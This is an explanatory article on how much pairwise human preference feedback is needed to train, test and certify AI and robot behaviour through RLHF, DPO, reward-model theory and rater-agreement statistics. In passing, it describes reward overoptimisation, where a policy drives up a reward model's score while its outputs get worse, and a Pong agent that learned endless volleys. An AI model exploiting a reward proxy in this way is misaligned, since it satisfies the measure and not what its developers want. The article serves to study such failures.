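# How much human preference feedback is needed to train and certify AI or robot behaviour

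## How pairwise comparisons train and test a system

Preference feedback is a way of teaching an AI system what people want by having them choose between examples of its behaviour. A rater sees two outputs side by side, such as two answers to a question or two short clips of a robot moving, and picks the better one. Each choice is called a comparison, or preference label. Developers use comparisons both to train systems and to test whether a trained system beats an alternative.

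The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a separate reward model, which developers fit to human comparisons. The system being trained is called the policy, which is a rule for choosing outputs or actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method on Atari games and simulated robots. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, to produce InstructGPT.

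InstructGPT's training recipe was the accepted one when ChatGPT appeared. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how recipes have since gained many more stages, including some that need no human judgement because a computer can check the answers, as with maths problems. Comparisons remain useful for tasks without an answer key, such as deciding which of two explanations is clearer.

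### From one choice to a changed policy

One prompt in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* is a Reddit post by a 28-year-old snowboarder who wonders whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. In one summary, the writer asks whether 28 is too late to become a gymnast. Another adds that the writer would be a beginner and lives in San Jose. If a rater picks the second summary, the stored record contains the post, the chosen summary and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason.

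Next comes the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that could already summarise, adding a final layer that outputs a single number for each summary. To turn two such scores into a prediction about the rater, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, or rewards, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the chance that the rater picks A. That chance depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Elo ratings in chess also use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

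Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison it minimises the logistic loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the model already scored the San Jose summary higher than the other by 1. The loss when the rater chose it is then 0.31, but it would have been 1.31 had the rater picked the other summary. The push on the score gap equals the probability that the model had given to the choice the rater did not make, so it is 0.27 for the San Jose choice and would have been 0.73 for the other. The update also changes weights that the model uses for every post, so a choice about gymnastics slightly shifts its scores for summaries of very different posts. A limited set of comparisons can therefore yield scores for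 text that no rater has read.

Developers then train the policy without further work from the raters. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI ran a million such episodes. Paying people to judge every one would have been very expensive, which is the main reason to use a reward model. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions.

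The policy does not receive the raw score. Developers subtract a penalty first:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this expression $x$ is the post, $y$ is the summary, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy writes that summary, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the policy that training started from. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. The penalty keeps the policy's summaries similar to those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. If the penalty is too weak, the reward model's score keeps rising while the summaries get worse, a problem known as overoptimisation.

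The same loop applies to robot movements, with small changes. Raters in the 2017 experiments compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the reward for a clip was the sum of the rewards for its individual moments. Raters could call two clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, and the researchers then left the pair out. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward.

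*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. For the best policy under the penalised objective, the reward gap between two answers equals $\beta$ times the difference between their log ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for the reward gap in the logistic loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no reinforcement learning stage.

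### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people's comparisons were much more consistent, especially for robot movements. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, had already tested the idea in seven experiments, each with 100 people, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants estimated numbers, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers converted the numerical answers into orderings and counted errors in both groups.

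Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For city distances, the error rate was 17% against 46%. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, had no right answer, and these most resemble judging a chatbot. For them, the researchers measured disagreement between participants. Comparing reduced disagreement only slightly, with 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for relevance, but the time saved was more substantial.

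AI judges show a similar pattern. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two language models judge advice for 300 situations. The models agreed on which of two pieces of advice was better 88% of the time when they compared each piece directly with a human reference, and 75% of the time when they scored each piece separately. Direct comparison also matched the majority human ranking more often.

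The drawback of pairwise comparisons is that each answer carries little information. A choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, and it provides a full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already gives one output a 73% chance of being preferred, the rater's answer can add at most 0.84 bits. At 95%, the limit is below 0.3 bits. A score between 0 and 100 can in principle convey far more, and Shah and colleagues concluded that comparisons give better estimates only where they are sufficiently less noisy than scores.

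Some interfaces collect more than a choice between two answers. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that recorded how strongly raters preferred one answer, though the developers still reduced the result to a binary signal for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, which could carry up to 36 bits if they were independent. But nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. When the team shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. A published total of "comparisons" can therefore overstate how much separate evidence the raters supplied.

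### Better is not the same as acceptable

Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the Bradley–Terry formula's predictions, because the formula uses only the gap between scores. Scores of 5 and 4, for example, imply the same choices as −5 and −6. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions produce identical preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot show whether the best answer to one question is as good as the worst answer to another. The zero point is a convention, which Stiennon's team set by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang's team did the same with answers written by its raters.

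A rater who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous answers leaves the same kind of record as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. Collecting more comparisons of this type does not help, because none of them records whether the chosen answer was safe.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) examines systems that generate several answers and deliver the one with the highest score. In its test, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Rho and Lee propose letting raters reject every answer on offer and fixing the reward for rejection at zero, so that a positive score means raters would rather accept the answer than reject it. Used as a filter, the resulting model cut such failures by 70%. This small change to the question shows whether an answer is acceptable, which ordinary comparisons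 can't do however many are collected, because they only rank answers against each other. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, labelled cases where neither answer was valid, but its creators discarded those cases before training.

Tests that use comparisons have the same limitation. They usually produce a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one system's output to another's. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but they preferred the same model only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. To assess acceptability, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters for separate yes-or-no labels, such as whether an output invented facts or gave harmful advice. Several of these problems were too rare for the team to find statistically significant differences between its models.

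### What "enough" can mean

A researcher who wants enough comparisons to estimate the reward can test whether the reward model predicts choices on pairs outside its training data, and whether outputs to which it gives a 73% chance of winning do win about 73% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends tests of this kind over interpreting the raw score. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted about 72% of choices by raters whose comparisons were in the training data, and about 70% of choices by other raters. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, which more data from the same people would not remove.

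A developer usually wants to know whether the comparisons are enough to improve the policy. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" of what developers want, and the 2017 experiments support this. On the simulated robots, policies trained with 1,400 computer-generated comparisons did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, even though the learned reward was an imperfect copy of it. This may be because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. In the Atari game Pong, Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless volleys, although the budget of 5,500 simulated comparisons was broadly the same as in runs that spread them out. As a policy changes, it reaches situations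 that the early comparisons never covered, so the timing of comparisons can matter as much as their number.

Training comparisons are poor evidence for certifying a finished system or supporting other claims about it. Most of them concern outputs of earlier versions. A high score from the reward model is also weak evidence, because training has pushed the policy towards whatever that model scores highly, whether or not the behaviour is good. An evaluator needs fresh judgements of the final system, and how many depends on the claim. Showing that raters prefer it to last year's version requires comparisons with that version, and more of them the closer the two are. Showing that it gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 conversations requires a very large number of yes-or-no judgements. If the true rate were ten times that limit, a reviewer who read 1,000 conversations would still have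 a 37% chance of finding no failures.

These questions need separate answers because they concern different quantities and require judgements of different outputs. The number of comparisons needed to estimate a reward depends on how varied the prompts are and how noisy the raters are. The number needed to improve a policy depends on how training changes its outputs. The number of trials needed to support a claim about rare failures depends on the claimed failure rate and the confidence required, regardless of how many comparisons developers used to train the system.

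## How reward estimates sharpen as comparisons accumulate

The easiest quantity to estimate is the difference in reward between two particular answers. Suppose many raters compare the same two answers, A and B. If the true gap, A's reward minus B's, is $\Delta$, then under the Bradley–Terry model each rater picks A with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$.

Let $y$ be 1 when a rater picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one choice, which is the logistic loss with its sign reversed, has a slope of $y-p$ with respect to $\Delta$. At the true gap this slope averages zero, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Statisticians call that variance the Fisher information of the choice, and it measures how sharply one choice separates the true gap from nearby values. Information from independent choices adds up, so after $n$ of them the standard error of the estimated gap is about

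$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25, when raters split evenly, and drops to 0.0475 when 95% of them choose A. Estimating the reward gap with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 400 comparisons for an even split, about 2,100 at 95%, and about 10,100 at 99%. Lopsided pairs need more comparisons because the size of the gap can be inferred only from how often raters choose B, which they rarely do.

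The number of comparisons needed to find the better of two answers depends on how strongly raters prefer it. When 95% of raters prefer A, a majority of five raters picks A 99.9% of the time. When the true gap in scores is only 0.1, so that 52.5% prefer A, 400 comparisons still give the wrong order about 16% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 to bring that down to 2%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the general rule that an estimate can reverse the order of two answers only if its error exceeds the true gap, which they call the margin. In their tests with small neural networks and computer-generated choices, spreading the true scores out evenly without changing their order made the learned rankings more accurate, especially when comparisons were few.

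### From one gap to a whole reward function

Developers can't ask 400 people about every pair of answers. Most pairs get one comparison, so the reward model has to pool evidence across them. The standard theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer:

$$r(x,y)=\theta_1\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(x,y)$$

For a language model, the features $\phi$ are usually the numbers that reach its last layer, and only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood fit satisfies

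$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the true gap for the $i$th collected pair, $\hat\Delta_i$ is the estimated gap, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at the largest gap the model allows. The squared error is of order $d/n$, and no method can guarantee a better rate without further assumptions. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same error, and halving the typical error requires four times as many comparisons.

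When most choices are close to even, the average squared error is about $4d/n$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons. Reaching an error of 0.1 with one feature therefore takes the 400 comparisons from before. With 4,096 features, a common width for a language model with 8 billion parameters, it takes about 1.6 million. But developers often need to know only which option has the higher reward. Pukdee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to the fixed features of a model of that size using only 10,000 comparisons, and the best of their fits ordered 82% of test pairs correctly.

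The number also falls if most features are irrelevant. Someone choosing a smartphone may care about price, camera and interface and ignore everything else. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that if only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, the best achievable squared error is of order

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}$$

With 50 relevant features out of 4,096, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 220, so the required number of comparisons falls by a factor of nearly 20, ignoring constants. The method that achieves this rate tries every possible set of $k$ features, which is not feasible. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights. It comes close to the best rate if the collected pairs vary enough across features. Otherwise, its guaranteed squared error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, so halving that guarantee takes four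 times as many comparisons.

Yao and colleagues report better predictions than standard methods on language-model data too. It is less clear that the sparsity assumption holds there, because a language model's internal features are not named attributes like price, and a preference about one simple property may depend on a mixture of thousands of them.

### Coverage and the pessimistic estimate

The $d/n$ rate describes the error averaged over the pairs that developers happened to collect. Zhu and colleagues give a case in which this average becomes tiny but the resulting policy is still bad. The case has four possible answers and two features that matter. For instance, the features could be rudeness, with a weight of −1, and a worked example, with a weight of 0.1. The polite answer with a worked example is best, with a reward of 0.1. The polite answer without one gets 0, the rude answer with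 one gets −0.9, and the rude answer without one gets −1.

Raters compare the two rude answers $n-1$ times but compare the rude and polite answers without examples only once. The estimated value of an example becomes very precise, while the estimated weight on rudeness depends on a single choice. About 27% of the time, the rater making that choice picks the rude answer. The fit then gives rudeness a positive weight, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward is rude. More comparisons between the two rude answers can't correct this, so the expected loss stays at or above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

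To repair this, Zhu and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate. They keep every set of weights that lies within the error bound around the fit, and give each policy the lowest average reward that any of those weights would assign to it:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;f\,\bigl\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\bigr\rVert$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate, where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers and $v$ is a reference vector, such as the most common one in the data. The second term penalizes uncertainty. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the collected pairs differ in each direction, $f$ is the size of the error bound, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. The penalty is larger in directions where fewer pairs differ. The developer then trains a policy to maximize $\hat J$.

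If the reference is the polite answer without an example, both rude answers receive a large penalty that does not shrink as $n$ grows, because only one comparison provides information about rudeness. The polite answer with an example receives only a small penalty because, although no rater saw it, the comparisons between the rude answers were enough to estimate the value of an example. The pessimistic policy's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

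Its loss is generally of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ is larger when the collected pairs cover the features of the best policy less well. The number of comparisons needed for a given loss therefore grows with the square of $\Lambda$. The pairs need to cover good behaviour, but not every possible answer.

Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of coverage to any family of reward functions. Their measure, connectivity, is low when two candidate reward functions can match on the collected pairs but differ on the answers that matter in use. They trained four reward models on 10,000 comparisons each and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Of the other datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus more on safety, and SHP comes from Reddit votes.

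| Training data | Connectivity to test pairs (×10⁻⁴) | Average learned margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight points across the four datasets, even with the same number of comparisons. Connectivity explains only part of this variation, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy. The evidence is also limited to these four datasets, and another reward model, rather than people, labelled the test pairs.

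### Human answers and trial runs

A robot may need millions of trial runs to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the number of human comparisons need not grow with the number of trials. Their method places an interface between the learning algorithm and the raters, which keeps track of all reward functions that fit the raters' answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new run, the interface checks how much those functions differ on the run's reward relative to one fixed reference run. If they give nearly the same value, the interface returns it without asking the raters. Otherwise, raters compare the new run with the reference run several times, and the interface converts the new run's share of wins into a reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

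Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of human comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

In this bound, $g$ is the error in the reward that the learning algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. The eluder dimension $d_R$ is roughly the number of times a new run's reward can differ from the prediction of a reward function that fits all the earlier runs. For a linear reward, it is about $d$. The number of trials does not appear in the bound, so when a task has complicated physics but a simple goal, the policy needs many trials but few human answers.

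That does not guarantee a small number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues consider a world with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where every state-action pair can have its own reward. Their bounds are of order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the bound on comparisons is more than 300 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants. These are upper limits and the real need may be much lower, but a rater has a lot to specify when the reward can be arbitrary.

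Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, analyse a procedure closer to common practice. It collects a batch of comparisons, fits the reward, and updates the policy $T$ times before collecting more. Human comparisons make up about $1/T$ of all the data, or 1% if $T$ is 100. This is consistent with the 2017 Atari and robot experiments, where people judged less than 1% of the interactions. The guarantee improves slowly, because the part of the loss from errors in the reward falls only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per batch, so halving that part takes 16 times as many comparisons.

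### When the reward scale is large

The cost of lopsided pairs becomes severe when gaps are large, because

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} = 2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}$$

This factor is 4 for equal answers, 22 for a gap of 3 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Questions with one correct answer can produce gaps this large, since nearly everyone prefers the correct answer to a wrong one.

The problem is especially important in online training, where the policy keeps writing new answers for raters to compare. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example that shows why. With the reward range set to 10, a poor answer has a reward of 0, a good one 8 and the best one 10. Against the poor answer, the good one loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the best one about once in 22,000, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell the good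 and best answers apart this way. When those two are compared directly, the best answer wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough.

Some training methods always draw one of the two answers from the starting policy, which may give mostly poor answers. Li and Yan prove that such a method can remain below the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range, up to about 11,000 in this example. This is a worst-case result, and they guarantee only a 1 in 64 chance of a shortfall of 0.01. Drawing both answers from the current policy can also fail. In another of their examples, the method favours two poor answers because the estimates of how they compare with a third, better one are uncertain. It then keeps comparing the poor answers with each other, which never resolves that uncertainty.

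*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-POPO, a method that avoids the exponential growth. Each stage compares answers from the policy in training with answers from a fixed opponent. The training objective includes a bonus for answers that might beat the opponent often, instead of the usual bonus for answers that might have a high reward. The trained policy then becomes the opponent for the next stage. Even a weak opponent is useful for one stage, because a policy that beats it almost every time must be better by at least a constant amount. After about $R$ stages, where $R$ is the reward range, the opponent is good enough that the remaining gaps are small and comparisons are informative again.

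The required number of comparisons is of order $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic terms. This is polynomial in $R$, but steep. Constants aside, $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 22, at which point the worse answer would win about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. The theorem therefore shows that exponential growth in $R$ is avoidable, but it is less useful for estimating how many labels a developer needs to buy.

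In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and labels from a preference model, SE-POPO's final win rate on prompts like those in training was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO. A separate test by Chen and colleagues supports their explanation more directly. After three rounds of DPO, drawing both answers from the current policy gave a 91% win rate over the starting model, compared with 89% when one answer came from the starting model.

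### What happens when the assumptions fail

Most of these results treat each choice as a noisy reading of one shared reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley–Terry model as only a local approximation to a complex feedback process. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer one. The pooled data imply a gap of 0.41, a mild preference that no rater holds, and more comparisons only estimate it more precisely. (What such disagreement costs is a question for the next section.)

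Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no single reward fits the choices, training converges to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions held and 6.6 points when they did not. They warn that the model may fit badly when developers create the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

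Raters who always picked the better option would cause a different problem, because their choices would reveal the order of outcomes but not how much better one is than another. They could not show whether a guaranteed middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. It can also be impossible to identify if the curve linking reward gaps to choices is unknown.

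The formulas also treat every choice as independent. If 20 raters each make 20 comparisons, and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 choices carry about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.17 instead of 0.1. Pairs taken from one ranking aren't independent either. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, still leads to the right reward with enough data. Fitting each ranking as a whole gives a more precise estimate from the same large dataset.

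The assumption of known features is the hardest to justify for modern reward models, because training usually changes the features along with the weights. The $p(1-p)$ formula still applies, since it describes the choice rather than the model that learns from it, but the $d/n$ rate does not carry over directly because $d$ is no longer fixed. Pukdee and colleagues give an error bound that covers neural networks, but their bound on squared error typically falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error could take 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. In their simulation, going from 128 to 32,768 comparisons cut a small network's reward error from 0.24 to 0.10. The $d/n$ rate would predict a sixteenfold reduction, though the narrow range of scores probably limited the initial error.

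Pessimism carries over to neural networks mainly as a design principle. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and they see the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy near the data, as a practical substitute. Wang and colleagues' bound allows any family of reward functions that contains the true one, but it is useful only if the eluder dimension is small. Du and colleagues prove a result for two-layer networks, but it includes an approximation error that shrinks with the sixteenth root of the network's width, so halving that error term would take a network 65,536 times as wide. None of these theorems gives a usable number of comparisons for a large reward model, so developers have to measure how accuracy improves as they add data.

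## How far human raters agree and what disagreement costs

Two people who see the same pair of answers often choose differently. One of them may have misread an answer, the answers may be so close that either choice is reasonable, or the raters may want different things. Extra comparisons average out misreadings, but they can't reconcile a rater who likes short answers with one who likes long ones. A developer therefore has to know both how much raters disagree and why to predict what more labels would achieve.

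### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, $A$, is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when the raters never agree on which items are faulty. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a test of whether AI assistants apply remembered preferences at the right times. Two annotators checked whether the request in each of 400 situations was natural and answerable, and they gave the same verdict 97.75% of the time. One rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with none in common.

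Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with $A_c$, the agreement expected if each rater answered at random while keeping to their own overall rates:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_c}{1-A_c}$$

By chance, both annotators would accept 0.9925 × 0.985 = 97.76% of the situations, and both would reject 0.0075 × 0.015 = 0.01%. Adding these before rounding gives an $A_c$ of 97.773%, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.97750-0.97773}{1-0.97773}\approx-0.01$$

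A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the same two annotators judged whether candidate replies were acceptable, they agreed only 87.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.73 because both verdicts were common and chance agreement was much lower. The kappa of zero for the requests does not prove that anyone was careless, because only nine of the 800 verdicts were rejections, too few to show whether the annotators could agree on them. To interpret agreement, a reader needs the raw figure, the kappa and the number of times each answer occurred.

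Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between raters of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the answers among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can count a small difference between answers as less disagreement than a large one. For the 400 requests, alpha is also −0.01.

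When raters choose between two outputs shown in random order, each side wins about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is $2A-1$, where $A$ is the observed agreement rate. Agreement of 73% therefore gives a kappa of 0.46. With more options, chance agreement is lower, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had raters pick the best of four outputs, where chance agreement is 25%. Its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, a kappa of about 0.47, which is nearly the same as for 73% agreement on pairs. They agreed with the hired raters on 46% of summaries, a kappa of about 0.28.

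### Agreement in published studies

In two early RLHF studies, people comparing model outputs agreed with each other about three quarters of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among a second group hired without the screening test, so screening did not produce higher agreement. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study, even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so some of the disagreement came from different readings of the task.

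*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes an early Anthropic assistant, reports a lower figure of about 63%. This is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 320 samples, so it doesn't directly measure how often two crowdworkers agreed. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it. They chose not to filter workers by agreement, hoping that varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

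Papers from 2026 often report human agreement as a benchmark for AI judges. Raters compared answers to the same prompt in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) and replies in dementia-care conversations in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026). *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) covers the persuasiveness of arguments, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) covers research ideas. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters instead decided whether a single response broke a particular rule.

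| Study | What raters judged | Raters and items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two arguments | Raters who passed two attention checks | 56%, α = 0.12 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Two research ideas, ties allowed | Items from a set of 150 | 44% exact, 90% without contradiction |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Two answers, ties allowed | 5 raters, 120 pairs | α = 0.47 |
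| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Two care replies | 3 raters per item, 400 items | κ = 0.52, α = 0.59 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | One response against one rule | 2 raters per item, 90 items | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |

Much of this spread comes from how the studies were designed. The raters of research ideas gave the same rating less than half the time, but they picked opposite sides only 10% of the time, because often one rater called a tie where another had a slight preference. In the comparison of answers, 63% of the disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who picked a side. Where both raters picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. The team had also left out a sixth rater who agreed less with the others, which tends to raise the published figure. Agreement also depends on how hard the comparison is. In the dementia-care study, kappa rose to 0.78 when one of the two systems was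 much easier to beat. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs and found 67% agreement overall, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of task.

Selecting which scores to keep can raise measured agreement even more. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of answers scored for helpfulness, the team gathered up to five scores per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and added human reviews. Weighted kappa, which penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones, rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Dropping the scores that disagreed most was bound to raise it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) converted the individual scores into preferences, including scores from samples left out of the public release, and calculated a weighted kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, another dataset, with four raters per pair, the figure was 0.268. So the 0.890 that *HelpSteer3-Preference*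 (2025) reports for its 40,476 samples is hard to interpret without knowing which judgements, if any, the team removed beforehand.

The figures above all compare different people. Test–retest consistency is the share of choices that the same person repeats later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal memories. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of cases (51 of 75), repeating 74% of their strong preferences (34 of 46) and 59% of their slight ones (17 of 29).

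With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 57% to 78%, and it should be wider because only ten people made the comparisons. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The 68% is also hard to compare with figures from forced choices, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. Still, the result suggests that part of the disagreement between two raters would also appear if one rater judged the same pairs again three days later.

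### What noise costs

Suppose that raters share a true preference on every pair, and that each independently departs from it with probability $e$. Two raters agree if both follow the true preference or both depart from it:

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A-1=(1-2e)^2$$

Suppose also that people truly prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs, 5 points more than an even split. Noise multiplies that lead by $1-2e$. When agreement is 73%, $e$ is about 16%, so the labels show a lead of only 3.4 points. The random error in the estimate hardly changes, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Seeing the smaller lead equally clearly therefore takes more labels by a factor of

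$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}=\frac{1}{2A-1}$$

This noise multiplier is 2.2 at 73% agreement and 3.8 at 63%. At the 56% found for persuasive arguments it is above 8.

The formula depends on certain assumptions, and when they fail, noise usually raises the number of labels needed by more than the formula predicts. One assumption is that the pattern being measured is weak. If people truly preferred the longer answer in 90% of pairs, measuring that share at 73% agreement would take 4.3 times as many labels as error-free raters would need for the same precision, although far fewer would be enough to show whether people prefer longer or shorter answers. The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly over pairs. Raters who always agree on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest also reach 73% agreement, but the multiplier is then 4.7, unless the developer can identify and drop the pairs on which they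 guess.

Anthropic's 63% fits the formula badly because it measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, not within one group. If the researchers had always picked the better answer, the crowdworkers would have picked it 63% of the time, and the multiplier for the crowdworkers' labels would be about 15. If the two groups wanted different things, no multiplier applies.

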